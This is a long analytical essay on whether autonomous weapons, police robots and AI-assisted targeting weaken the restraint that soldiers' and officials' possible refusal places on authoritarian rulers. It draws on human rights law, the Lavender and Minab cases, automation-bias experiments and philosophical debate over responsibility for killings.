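Machines also break down and make mistakes. *Swords and Shields*, an article in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, describes how a few stickers on a stop sign misled an autonomous car, and warns that an enemy might manipulate autonomous weapons into firing on their own side. This unreliability gives an army that tries to obey the laws of war a reason to delay deploying such weapons.

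A ruler who wants to terrify a city can tolerate much more error from autonomous weapons. A machine that can't tell a protester from a passer-by may still clear a street, and the random deaths may add to the fear. He would object only if the machine fired on his own guards or broke down during the operation.

A ruler who replaces soldiers with autonomous weapons should worry more about failures that happen all at once. Soldiers obey or refuse for different reasons, so a ruler can usually count on some of them. But if his weapons all run the same software, one flaw might disable them all or let someone else take control of them. Forethought thinks this danger would grow if most military systems came from a single AI developer and reused the same code.

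Better AI could make such flaws easier both to find and to repair, so it is hard to say whether the objection will weaken. Either way, the risk of hacking offers a crowd little direct protection, because a foreign government or a faction close to the ruler would be most able to hack a military fleet, and neither necessarily cares what happens to the protesters. The risk might still make a ruler keep more human soldiers than he would otherwise want.

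### The ruler's fear of his programmers

A ruler who replaces his generals with software must trust whoever controls the software. This guardianship dilemma is in one respect worse than the one he had with his generals. A general who wants to seize power needs other officers to follow him, and any of them may inform on him, whereas an engineer who can command the whole fleet may need no accomplices. The hidden loyalties that Forethought fears in a democracy would be just as dangerous to a dictator.

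Veitch (2025) argues in *Algorithmic A-Legality* that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. Such states control people with punishments and with appeals to loyalty, sacrifice and honour. Neither works on an AI agent, which has no fear of prison and can only simulate devotion to the party. Attackers outside the state's borders can also reach the agent.

Veitch's point about loyalty matters less if the machines do as instructed. A landmine, for example, cannot change sides. The argument applies better to advanced AI agents that behave unpredictably. A cautious ruler could instead choose simpler weapons that recognise a uniform or a face and do little else, but he would then need more people to direct them.

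Rulers could adapt the methods they now use against generals. A dictator could divide his machines between two companies and have each inspect the other's code, much as other dictators have had rival armies watch one another. This would cost more, and the two halves of the fleet might work badly together. He could also keep human guards around the palace and use machines only in the provinces.

A ruler's fear of his programmers seems likely to outlast most of the other objections. Even if AI did all the technical work, a ruler who cannot read the code would have to trust a person or another machine to confirm that the fleet obeys him. This might make a nervous ruler automate slowly, but it does not give his subjects anyone likely to refuse an order on their behalf, because an engineer with that much power may prefer to rule the country himself.

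### Ruling by terror alone

A ruler with perfectly obedient weapons would still need people to run the country, because drones that can kill striking railway workers can't drive the trains. Roff's essay on Duck of Minerva grants that leaders need large bureaucracies, that their staff want something in return, and that surveillance and terror rarely work for long. But it notes that no ruler has yet tried surveillance and terror without depending on human enforcers, and that a leader with foreign aid or natural resources might survive this way. Even limited success would encourage other rulers to do the same.

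A ruler can also depend on people who don't carry weapons. In Croissant and colleagues' study, rulers who fell after their armies had fired on protesters usually fell because their own allies had turned on them. Armed machines would reduce the threat from allies whose power comes from commanding troops more than the threat from those who run the central bank or the electricity grid.

This objection weakens only when AI can do both civilian and military work. Kulveit and colleagues compare that future to present-day rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and so depend less on taxing their citizens. A government that could tax the output of AI systems would be in a similar position, and a general strike would hurt it much less. Forethought argues that after a coup, the new ruler could use AI to replace striking workers and eventually even the people who had helped him take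 power.

A ruler who lives on oil exports and employs foreigners to run the oilfields needs little from his subjects except that they do not overthrow him. If he could also hire foreign technicians to run a few thousand armed drones, he would need few of his subjects as soldiers.

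## Robots and automated force in policing

A ruler who needed few soldiers would still face marches, strikes and funerals, and police deal with most of those. In all 40 uprisings that Croissant and colleagues studied, the police and other internal forces had cracked down before the ruler called on the army. In Iran, the Revolutionary Guards, the Basij and the police shot protesters in January 2026 while the regular army guarded buildings. If a government is restrained by its need for people willing to use force against its citizens, much of that restraint has to come from police officers and militiamen.

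Police officers seem less likely than soldiers to provide this check, as Grewal notes. Police robots could still weaken it, even though they would mostly replace officers who would have obeyed anyway. Those 40 rulers needed their armies only because the police had failed to contain the protests. A police force with enough machines might contain such protests, and the ruler would then never have to give the army an order that it could refuse, even if the army itself had no robots.

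### When the police may use force

International standards for police use of force are much stricter than the rules of war. The UN General Assembly adopted a code of conduct for law enforcement officials in 1979, and a UN congress on crime prevention added principles on force and firearms in 1990. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, derives three tests from these documents, all of which an officer must meet. Force must be necessary for a legitimate aim and proportionate to the threat, and lethal force must be a last resort. An officer may fire a gun only against a grave danger, such as an imminent threat of death or serious injury, and only when milder means would not work.

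These tests apply throughout the encounter. Suppose a man with a knife is walking towards a passer-by. An officer may be entitled to shoot if nothing else would stop him in time. If the man drops the knife, the officer immediately loses that entitlement, even after taking aim. If he keeps the knife but the passer-by gets behind a locked door, the officer may have to go back to talking.

A soldier at war must distinguish combatants from civilians, and must not attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage. But he may kill a sleeping enemy combatant without first trying to arrest him. A weapon that recognises only enemy tanks might therefore be lawful on some battlefields. The police may not shoot any class of people on sight, so a police weapon cannot rely on recognising a type of target.

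The difference gives a government a reason to describe its opponents as an armed enemy. Calling a protest a war doesn't legally make it one, but it may change what people with guns believe they are allowed to do.

The standards are even stricter for crowds. The police may never use firearms to disperse a non-violent assembly. When some protesters are violent, officers still may not fire indiscriminately, and they must try to separate violent people from peaceful ones. This can be hard because peaceful protesters may wear helmets and gas masks, and somebody who throws a punch may be defending himself.

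### What police robots do now

The best-known police killing with a robot involved hardly any automation. On 7 July 2016 a gunman, Micah Johnson, shot dead five police officers at a protest march in Dallas and took cover in a college building. After negotiations failed, officers attached about a pound of explosive to a bomb-disposal robot, steered it close to him and detonated the charge. It was apparently the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. The police chief, David Brown, told reporters that other options would have exposed officers to grave danger.

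On 29 November 2022, San Francisco's Board of Supervisors voted 8 to 3 to let the police use robots to kill when lives were at imminent risk. Senior officers would have had to authorise each use, so a person would still have decided. The police department said it might fit robots with explosives but had no plans to give them guns. A week later, after a public outcry, the board reversed itself and barred lethal use.

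Governments elsewhere have mostly used remote machines on crowds, suspected gang members and travellers.

| Place and date | Machine | Who decides to fire |
|---|---|---|
| Gaza boundary fence, 2018 | Israeli drones that dropped tear gas on protesters | A remote operator |
| West Bank, 2022 | Israeli turrets that fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets | A soldier, by remote control |
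| Haryana, India, 2024 | Police drones that dropped tear gas on marching farmers | A remote operator |
| Haiti, from 2025 | Small explosive drones that a government task force uses against gangs | A remote operator |
| Shenzhen airport, China, 2016 | A patrol robot with an electric-shock device | A remote operator, according to reports at the time |
| Singapore, 2021 | Patrol robots with cameras, on trial | Nobody, because they are unarmed |

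Several Chinese cities have sent wheeled and humanoid robots on patrol beside officers, mainly to film and make announcements. Manufacturers advertise models that fire nets or tear gas, but these advertisements are not evidence that any police force has used one on a crowd.

The West Bank turrets come closest to an autonomous weapon. The Associated Press reported in 2022 that they use artificial intelligence to track targets, which leaves the soldier little to do except choose someone and fire. People in the street would probably not notice if the army let the software take over those two steps as well.

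A human operator doesn't guarantee restraint. One attack by human-operated drones in Haiti killed at least eight children in Port-au-Prince in September 2025, according to the Associated Press.

### The argument that autonomous force is always unlawful

In 2013, Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and the UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, became the first UN official to warn publicly about autonomous weapons. He argued that robots are good at quantitative problems but have limited ability to make the qualitative assessments that decisions about human life often require. For example, a machine can measure how fast a man is running, but whether he is attacking someone or fleeing from someone depends on his intentions. Heyns doubted that machines could understand intentions well enough to choose the right level of force.

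In 2016 Heyns and Maina Kiai, the special rapporteur on peaceful assembly, applied this view to protests. They wrote that officers must "remain personally in control of the actual delivery or release of force". The Dallas police would have met this standard, but an officer who only watches a machine and can stop it would not, nor would an official who picks the targets and leaves the shooting to software. The standard fits the argument about rulers better than most formulas do, because it requires a person to carry out the force as well as decide on it.

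Human Rights Watch (2014) published what it calls the first detailed assessment of the risks autonomous weapons pose in law enforcement. Its 2025 report considers whether they could meet the three legal tests for using force, which must be necessary, proportionate and a last resort. A machine may misjudge whether force is necessary because it misses a tone of voice or a facial expression. People may also behave differently in front of a robot, and it could mistake their fear of it for a threat. Judging proportionality requires assessing a suspect's state of mind and demands, and Human Rights Watch doubts that a machine could be programmed or trained to do this. Police officers can often avoid force by appealing to someone's reason or feelings to end a standoff, and Human Rights Watch thinks it unlikely that a machine could do this as well as a person.

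Volker Türk, the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, said on 13 November 2026 that the police should use neither lethal nor less lethal autonomous weapons, according to Blick's *Volker Türk*. He argued that any force used by machines would be unlawful because they cannot keep assessing, in each situation, whether force is necessary and whether something less harmful would do. He spoke just before treaty talks in Geneva, which reached a deadlock, as Deen (2026) reported in *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*.

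Türk's conclusion is absolute, but it rests on a claim about what machines can do, which can become outdated. Machines can now hold fluent conversations, so it is less obvious than it was in 2014 that one could never persuade an armed man to put down his gun. Human Rights Watch partly allows for this by limiting some of its claims to the present. It also raises objections that better technology would not remove, such as that a machine cannot respect the value of the life it takes.

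The argument would be more durable if it shifted the burden of proof. The UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, has said that governments should not develop or operate autonomous weapons unless their use has been shown to conform with the right to life. On that view, a police force would have to show that its machine could apply the three tests on a real street, and a good record in simulations would probably not be enough. The committee was stricter about protests, saying in 2020 that the police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly.

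None of this directly addresses how a ruler might use police robots. A machine that can tell a stone-thrower from a bystander can probably also tell an organiser from the other marchers, and whoever controls it can decide which of them to target. Technical progress that weakens Türk's objection could therefore make the machine more useful to a dictator, who could remove the few people who hold a movement together instead of threatening everyone in the square more or less at random.

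### A machine that can afford to wait

Police officers sometimes kill people because they are afraid. A robot has no life to lose, and this is the best argument for sending one.

Suppose an officer thinks there is a probability p that a man is reaching for a gun. Let D be the harm if he is and the officer waits, and K the harm of shooting a man who was reaching for his phone. Waiting has an expected cost of pD and shooting has an expected cost of (1 − p)K, so the officer shoots when

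p > K / (K + D).

An officer who weighs his own death and the other man's equally shoots once he is more than 50 per cent sure that the man is about to kill him. A frightened officer who gives his own death four times the weight shoots at 20 per cent. If the man can only damage a robot, and that loss counts for a hundredth of a life, the threshold rises to 99 per cent. The law should also become stricter, because self-defence is one of the main grounds on which an officer may fire, and an operator a mile away cannot claim it.

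This advantage disappears when the suspect can hurt somebody else, and it depends on the police wanting to wait. In Dallas, the police used an expendable robot to deliver a bomb instead of waiting, although the case for waiting was weaker there than in most standoffs because Johnson had already killed five people and was threatening to kill more.

A remotely operated robot is just as expendable as an autonomous one and leaves the decision with a person, so this calculation doesn't require autonomy. Autonomy mainly adds speed. A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics points out that automated systems already perceive better and react faster than people in many ways, that waiting for a human slows them down, and that human judgement is fallible too. The post is about war, where milliseconds may matter. They matter much less in policing when a robot can wait for an hour, though a gunman in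 a school would be an exception.

A robot can also record everything it sees, which would help a court establish what happened. But in a dictatorship the government keeps the recordings, which show protesters' faces as well as police conduct. Kiai and Heyns warned that filming a crowd can itself frighten people away from protests. Human Rights Watch lists France, Hong Kong and the occupied Palestinian territory among the places where authorities have used surveillance drones on protesters.

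Human Rights Watch concedes that machines would not act out of fear or anger, but argues that they would also lack people's natural reluctance to hurt one another. When the organization released its report, lead author Bonnie Docherty acknowledged that soldiers and police officers often violate human rights egregiously. She still thought replacing them with machines would be worse, because people are at least able to respect those rights.

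Whether police robots would save lives depends on why the police are killing people. Where most police killings come from panic or bad temper, robots might well save lives. But the forces that fired machine guns at Iranian crowds were part of a coordinated nationwide operation and do not seem to have acted out of panic, so removing officers' fear would have saved few of the victims. A democracy could therefore have good reasons to buy police robots and still regret it when a later government inherits them.

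### Ending a protest without killing anyone

If robots allow the police to use less force, an authoritarian ruler also benefits. A reader commenting on Heather Roff's essay on Duck of Minerva argues that riot-control robots could make protests easier to suppress without creating powerful symbols. With no officers to protect, the police could rely more on non-lethal force. There would then be fewer funerals for protesters to march at and fewer killings that might make soldiers question their loyalty.

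People are also more likely to obey an order to use tear gas than an order to shoot. In the earlier model, a soldier told to shoot refused if he thought it more than 40 per cent likely that the others would refuse. A drone pilot told to release tear gas still decides whether to do it, but will feel less guilt and has less reason to fear a trial. If the guilt falls from 4 to 1 and a new government's penalty from 5 to 1, while the punishment for refusing alone stays at 10, the pilot refuses only if that likelihood is above 82 per cent.

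Cheap machines could also break up protests before they grow. Suppose several thousand people would join a march once they saw 500 others there, but drones break up every gathering at 200. Those thousands stay at home, and nobody learns how many would have come. Peter Asaro, a philosopher at the New School quoted by Human Rights Watch, thinks the threat of automated violence could by itself keep tyrants in power, much as fear of the police and the army often does now. A country ruled this way might have very few deaths at protests because it has almost no protests.

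In the earlier hypothetical set of 100 confrontations, troops fired on 57 crowds, and the ruler's fear that troops would refuse to fire spared another 40. If each shooting kills 30 people and ends the protest, 1,710 people die and 57 protests end. Suppose the ruler instead has drones that can disperse any crowd, killing one person each time on average. If he uses them in all 100 cases, 100 people die and 100 protests end. That is 1,610 fewer deaths, but 43 more protests ended.

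The drones cause fewer deaths in the square, but whether they are better overall depends on what the 43 protests would have achieved. Most protests achieve little, but if one of the 43 would have removed a ruler who instead tortures prisoners for another twenty years, the drones might cause more deaths than they prevent, and fewer people would see those deaths.

The drones may not work so well in practice. Hong Kong's police fired thousands of rounds of tear gas in 2019, but the protests went on for months. The Indian farmers flew kites to bring down the drones that were dropping tear gas on them. Tear-gas canisters and sponge-tipped bullets can also blind or kill people, and a badly injured student can become a symbol as easily as a dead one. It is also uncertain whether killing protesters leads security forces to defect. In Madagascar, at least 22 people had died before CAPSAT announced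 that it would not shoot, but Iran's forces killed thousands without any visible mass defection. A ruler in Iran's position may gain little from less lethal weapons, because his guards are willing to use lethal ones.

Robots with less lethal weapons would help a ruler most where the police are limited and the army is unreliable, as in many weak autocracies and some democracies with ambitious presidents. Yet many rules on armed robots focus on killing. A 2015 law in North Dakota, for example, bans lethal weapons on police drones but not less lethal ones. Türk's proposed ban would cover less lethal weapons, but only autonomous ones. A president with a few hundred gas-dropping drones, each flown by a human pilot, would comply with both.

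## What human approval adds, and when it is a formality

The pilots of those drones could refuse to release the gas. How much this restrains the president depends on how likely they are to refuse and what happens if they do. Most research on human control of weapons is about whether people make fewer mistakes than machines, but some of it is also relevant to refusal.

### The choice not to fire

In a June 2025 post on Oxford University's AI ethics blog, the legal scholars Shany and Shereshevsky defend human presence without assuming that soldiers are wise or kind. They point out that the laws of war permit soldiers to kill enemy fighters but do not generally oblige them to. A soldier may spare an enemy out of compassion, for political reasons, from confusion or on a whim, so soldiers kill fewer people than the law allows. A machine programmed to attack every lawful target would remove this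 restraint, even if it always obeyed the law.

They also argue that human dignity requires some possibility of a different outcome, for the attacker as well as the target. They accept that a future machine might imitate restraint, and that autonomous weapons might still be justified if they reduced suffering enough.

For the argument about rulers, it helps that motive doesn't matter, since the South Korean delays worked whether they came from conscience or confusion. But Shany and Shereshevsky require only that refusal remain possible. They think even a heavily constrained choice, such as approving targets that a machine recommends, could be enough for dignity. A bare possibility of refusal does not deter a ruler. If an official has to approve the killing of 500 people on a list and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of sparing each of them, he has a choice in every case but spares, on average, one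 person for every two such lists.

### Frightened, tired and angry soldiers

Heller, a professor of international law in Copenhagen, argues in *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023) that critics compare these weapons with an idealised soldier who sees accurately, reasons well and controls his emotions. He draws on decades of psychological research to show that real soldiers fall short of this ideal and that training does little to correct their errors. People holding a gun are more likely to see guns in other people's hands. Angry American soldiers were more likely than others to hit and kick non-combatants. In one experiment, anxious police officers made almost twice as many wrong decisions about shooting as calm ones, and shot nearly one in five suspects who were surrendering.

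Most of this evidence is about mistakes, such as a soldier taking a phone for a gun. These mistakes endanger crowds, but a ruler who orders a massacre does so deliberately, and a soldier who sees the situation accurately might still carry out the order. Fear and anger are more relevant because they may make soldiers readier to shoot, with or without orders.

Heller also responds to the claim that soldiers can disobey. He thinks they are far more likely to carry out illegal orders than to refuse them, given how many civilians armed groups deliberately kill. He cites a list of 20 conflicts that each cause more than 1,000 such deaths a year. The list shows that the check often fails, but it is little help in judging how often the check works, because it omits massacres that refusal, or the fear of it, prevented.

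Heller's most relevant evidence is a Norwegian study in which 59 per cent of severely sleep-deprived cadets were willing to follow an order to shoot at people they could not positively identify as combatants. Heller takes this as a sign of how badly exhaustion affects judgement, but it also means that 41 per cent were not willing. In the earlier example, a ruler needed 600 of 1,000 soldiers to obey. If each soldier independently had a 59 per cent chance of obeying, the operation would fail almost three times in four. Cadets in an exercise risk much less by refusing than soldiers in a dictatorship do, so a larger share of the soldiers would probably obey.

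Bogosian, who served in a field artillery unit, doubts that soldiers deliberate about killing, because they memorise rules about when they may shoot and then follow them. In an artillery attack, an observer requests fire, a fire direction centre checks the coordinates, and gun crews set the angle they are given. Nobody in this sequence considers whether the killing as a whole is right. Several people could still stop the attack, but the crews who fire the guns may not know whom they are shooting at.

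### Milgram's volunteers and Marshall's riflemen

Two older bodies of research still influence what people expect of soldiers, though later researchers have cast doubt on both. In the early 1960s the psychologist Stanley Milgram told volunteers at Yale University to give a man increasingly severe electric shocks, which were fake. In the best-known version, 26 of 40 volunteers continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

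That version makes people look more obedient than Milgram's work as a whole does. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry pooled 21 versions in *Meta-Milgram* (2014) and found that 44 per cent of 740 volunteers reached the maximum shock. The rate varied widely with the arrangement. Only 4 of 40 volunteers went to the end when two actors posing as participants refused to continue, but 37 of 40 did when somebody else pressed the switch and the volunteer just helped. Gina Perry and colleagues reported in 2020 that volunteers who believed the shocks were real were more likely to stop, so the totals may overstate how willing people are to hurt someone.

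Nobody in Milgram's laboratory faced prison for refusing, as soldiers can, which limits the comparison. But the two variations fit the rest of the evidence well. Refusal spreads when people can see it, and people who assist without inflicting the harm themselves seem to refuse least.

The American army historian S. L. A. Marshall made the opposite case, claiming in *Men Against Fire* (1947) that no more than about a quarter of American infantrymen in the Second World War fired their weapons in a typical battle. The military historian Roger Spiller reported in 1988 that he could find no evidence that Marshall had collected such figures. Robert Engen later studied questionnaires that Canadian infantry officers had completed during the war and found no sign of such widespread failure to fire.

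Heller prefers a figure from the Vietnam War, where about 90 per cent of soldiers fired, but he takes it second-hand from a book chapter on military robots. Both figures also describe soldiers facing an enemy who shoots back. Croissant and colleagues' study of 40 uprisings is much better evidence of whether soldiers will fire on unarmed crowds, and the army fired in 19 of those uprisings.

### Accepting what the machine suggests

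A person who approves a machine's targets may also start accepting them without checking them properly, a tendency called automation bias. Heller cites research suggesting that experts are as prone to it as novices, that warnings do not prevent it, and that it gets worse as the machine becomes more reliable. Reminding people that a system can fail may instead make them distrust it too much. In 1988 the crew of the American warship Vincennes disregarded correct information from their own combat system and shot down an Iranian airliner, killing 290 people.

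Recent experiments with military participants are less alarming. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 young people who had attended university, taken from an earlier nine-country survey by Horowitz and Kahn (2023). Participants had seven or ten seconds to judge whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser described as an AI or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which was sometimes wrong, and participants could change their answers.

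In the easier rounds with an AI adviser, cadets switched to a wrong answer on its advice 3.9 per cent of the time, compared with 9.0 per cent for civilians. These percentages seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For only the rounds in which the AI was wrong, Kahn and colleagues estimated that cadets followed it 8.3 per cent of the time and civilians 18.2 per cent.

They also report that cadets rejected correct advice in 44.4 per cent of rounds and civilians in 45.1 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate their distrust, because they seem to include people who had already given the right answer and had nothing to change. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when they heard that the adviser, human or AI, had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 per cent when they heard that testing was still under way. This second result is more useful to a ruler, because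 it suggests that an army can get its operators to agree with a system more often by telling them how well it has performed.

In a larger experiment that came closer to real targeting, Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky built a replica of a military targeting system and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel on it (*Black Box Warfare*, 2026). Participants were less willing to approve a strike when the information came from the system than when it came from human intelligence officers, especially if many civilians might die. More detailed information removed the difference. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky writes that the three researchers found no automation bias, but cautions that this is a single study with clear limitations.

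One reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026) wonders whether the participants behaved differently because researchers were watching. Another reader writes in a summary that participants who felt vengeful towards the enemy approved more strikes. If so, a ruler may gain more by stirring up hatred of the protesters than by redesigning the screen.

These experiments measure whether people trust a machine and catch its errors, but a ruler's list of opponents may contain no errors. Automation bias helps the ruler mainly when the list misdescribes people. An operator who would refuse to kill a student may agree to kill an "armed terrorist" without checking whether the label is true. The cadets could compare the advice with a picture, but the operator may have nothing to compare the label with. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes automation bias, in which a commander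 sees several plausible targets and gives the machine's choice too much weight, from a process that narrows the options before he sees them. Better judgement does not help the commander in the second case, because he never sees the alternatives.

### Twenty seconds per target in Gaza

In April 2024 the Israeli-Palestinian magazine *+972* reported on a system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said it had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on a target before authorising a bombing, mainly to check that the target was male. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said analysts had to examine each target independently.

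The figure of 20 seconds is still disputed. Kahn and colleagues, citing later reporting in the *Washington Post*, think it was probably wrong. They attribute the use of Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders had decided to accept. But *Black Box Warfare* repeats the figure as something that reports suggested, according to a passage quoted by a reader on Schneier on Security.

If Kahn and colleagues are right, the operators were applying a policy rather than deferring blindly to a machine. That would hardly make them a better political check. An operator who trusts a machine too much might learn to question it, but an operator instructed to treat a certain score as sufficient has to break a rule to spare anyone who reaches it.

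The time spent on each target also determines how many people a government needs to approve them. Suppose officers had approved all 37,000 names at 20 seconds each. That would have taken about 206 hours, or 26 days for one person working eight hours a day. At half an hour per name, finishing in the same period would have required 90 people. Faster approval therefore means that fewer people are in a position to object, and that each has less time to form an objection.

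Shereshevsky worries more about the number of targets than about automation bias. In his example, human analysts find 100 lawful targets in a year, while an AI system finds 50 in a day. Armies have often left lawful targets alone because they could not find or attack them all, and this restraint disappears as their capacity grows. He leaves open whether armies in a bitter war would cause as much destruction without such systems. The same reasoning applies to a secret police force that has time to investigate only 100 dissidents a year. If an AI system gave it 50 new names a day, it would have more than 18,000 a year, and an official could still approve every one.

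### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two American missiles hit an elementary school in the city of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry, and most of the details come from officials who spoke to Bloomberg.

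The school's site had once been part of a military compound, and the main targeting database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guards facility. Zee News' *US analyst flagged Iran school years before strike* describes how an analyst noticed changes there in 2019. The analyst recorded them in a separate system with no connection to that database, and the warning never reached the people who prepared the targets.

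The people preparing the target lists used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that the system helped them do in minutes much of the work that had previously taken hours. Nobody from the teams responsible for reducing civilian harm reviewed the site. The United States had shrunk those teams, and the campaign hit more than 1,000 targets in its first 24 hours.

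Maven's role is in dispute. Officials quoted in Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery* said that some staff had relied on it too heavily and expected it to flag outdated intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. These accounts are compatible, because Maven may have worked as designed while its users relied on it for a check it did not perform. Former officials quoted by O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, likewise said that AI systems in the war had largely worked as programmed, and that people may have been unable to keep up. Palantir has since added tools that recheck the intelligence behind a target.

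Several people could have stopped the strike, and presumably would have if they had known children were in the building. Their consciences made no difference because they had the wrong information. A ruler could deliberately mislead people in the same way by leaving an old label in a database or inserting a false one.

### When approval works as a political check

The evidence suggests six conditions under which a person's approval is likely to restrain a ruler.

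- The person knows who the target is. Otherwise he can spare the victim only by accident, as in Minab.
- He has time to examine the target and to find out what his colleagues intend to do. Twenty seconds is too short for either.
- He can refuse without ruining himself. Presumably few people would refuse at any price.
- He is one of many people whose cooperation the ruler needs. A ruler can easily replace one person, but not half an army.
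- The ruler has not chosen him solely for loyalty.
- He can make his refusal known, so that others may follow.

These conditions can conflict, because the safest refusals, such as pretending that a radio is broken, are also the hardest for others to notice. They can also partly compensate for one another. Soldiers who fear punishment may still refuse if there are enough of them and they can see each other wavering.

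| Condition | Infantryman facing a crowd | Drone operator | Official approving a list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the target | Sees that people are unarmed | Sees a video image and perhaps a label | Sees a name and a summary |
| Has time | Often hours before the order, but seconds after it | Perhaps hours with one drone, seconds with fifty | As long as the ruler allows |
| Can refuse safely | Can aim high | Hard if a console records everything | Can query a few names, but not all |
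| Is one of many | One of hundreds or thousands | One of a few dozen if each operator has many drones | May be the only one |
| Not chosen solely for loyalty | Usually, except in special units | Less likely, because the ruler can screen a small group | Unlikely |
| Can make refusal known | Comrades can see him | Only if operators share a room or can talk | Only by resigning publicly or leaking |

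The infantryman meets most of the conditions, and yet armies have often fired on crowds. They make refusal more likely without guaranteeing it.

How well a drone operator knows a target depends heavily on how the ruler organises the work. A crew that controls one drone may watch a man for days and know more about him than a soldier knows about anyone in a crowd. Heller is less optimistic and describes the people on an operator's screen as little more than moving smudges. An operator with 50 drones sees each target poorly and only for a short time.

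The official is the weakest check, although he makes the most explicit decision to kill. In 1937 and 1938, Stalin and a few colleagues signed 383 lists with more than 40,000 names, and the secret police shot most of the people on them. Human approval at the top did not restrain Stalin, because he was the one giving it. He still needed many people to make the arrests and carry out the shootings.

Heller's own proposal would meet even fewer of the conditions. He wants people to certify an autonomous weapon before battle instead of controlling each attack. They would choose a lawful type of target and check that the machine can attack it properly. They would be calmer than soldiers under fire and would probably make fewer mistakes. But someone who certifies a weapon in a laboratory may not know whom it will kill, and a later ruler can use the weapon without asking that person again.

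### A rule that one person must approve

Suppose a country's law requires a human to approve every lethal strike. Its president has a list of 1,000 opposition organisers and enough armed drones to find them. He appoints a loyal official, who spends 20 seconds on each name and approves all the strikes in less than six hours. The president has complied with the law because a person approved every strike, but he needed only one person's consent.

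If the official refuses, the president can ask somebody else. Even if nine in ten candidates would refuse, a president who can ask up to 20 has an 88 per cent chance of finding one who will approve the list. But a president who needed 600 of 1,000 soldiers to comply would fail if nine in ten refused.

Asking one official after another hurts a leader if the refusals become public. In October 1973 Richard Nixon wanted to dismiss the prosecutor investigating him. The attorney general and his deputy resigned rather than do it, and the third official carried out the order. The resignations caused an outcry that helped end Nixon's presidency. A ruler who can ask candidates in secret and jail those who refuse avoids most of this damage.

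Armies can also keep human approval while losing many of the people who might object. Kahn and colleagues describe how an American army corps using Maven and 20 people matched the performance of a targeting unit that needed more than 2,000 during the invasion of Iraq. A commander could have approved every target in both cases. But if a government used such a system against its own citizens, about 1,980 fewer people would see the target list in time to delay it or warn someone on it.

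## Who answers for an unlawful killing

When 20 people prepare a target list instead of 2,000, fewer people can object to it and fewer can stand trial for it later. Philosophers and lawyers have argued for nearly two decades about whether anyone could fairly stand trial for a killing by an autonomous weapon. Most focus on battlefields and on what we owe the dead. The dispute also matters for restraining authoritarian rulers, because people who expect to answer for a killing may refuse to take part.

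### Sparrow's surrendering soldiers

In *Killer Robots*, the philosopher Sparrow (2007) imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It recognizes that the soldiers want to surrender and kills them for a reason, perhaps to avoid having to guard prisoners. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow asks who should be charged when there is no pilot, and considers three candidates.

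The programmers may have warned the army that the machine sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case the army accepted the risk. A machine that learns from experience will also make choices its programmers could not predict or control. Sparrow thinks blaming them for those choices, unless they were negligent, would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

Armies prefer to hold the commanding officer responsible, as they do when an artillery shell lands in the wrong place. Sparrow accepts this for existing weapons, which have little autonomy. But if a machine chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them. Punishing the officer therefore becomes less fair as the machine's autonomy increases.

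The machine itself is the only one left to blame. Sparrow argues that we can punish something only if it can suffer, and only if its suffering would make us feel we had wronged it if we later found it innocent. A machine like that would be a moral person, and sending it to war would be no better than sending a soldier.

Sparrow also holds that killing in war can be just only if somebody can be responsible for each death. Otherwise we treat our enemies like vermin, and their relatives never learn who killed them or why. He concludes that using such weapons would be unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

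The aircraft in this example does something that nobody ordered. But a ruler who sends machines to kill protesters intends the killings, so he is a murderer. SIPRI (2022), a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, finds no dispute that someone who deliberately programs a weapon to attack civilians is guilty. But it warns that an autonomous weapon may help its user hide what he intended or knew. The ruler can say that the machines malfunctioned. If he had sent soldiers instead, he could say that they panicked, but they would have a strong reason to contradict him.

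### Recklessness, compensation and new crimes

Many philosophers think Sparrow lets the commander off too easily. Leveringhaus (2022), in *Morally Repugnant Weaponry?*, points out that people who deploy an unpredictable weapon know it is unpredictable. They cannot foresee exactly what it will do, but they choose to expose others to the risk.

Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, make a similar point using one of Sparrow's comparisons. Sparrow likens autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but understand too little to be blamed. Simpson and Müller reply that Joseph Kony, whose Lord's Resistance Army abducted children and armed them, is plainly responsible for the killings those children carried out. They accept a smaller gap in responsibility. If engineers build a bridge to a sensible standard and a once-in-300-years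 flood destroys it, nobody is to blame for the deaths. The same could be true of deaths caused by a well-tested weapon in very unusual conditions.

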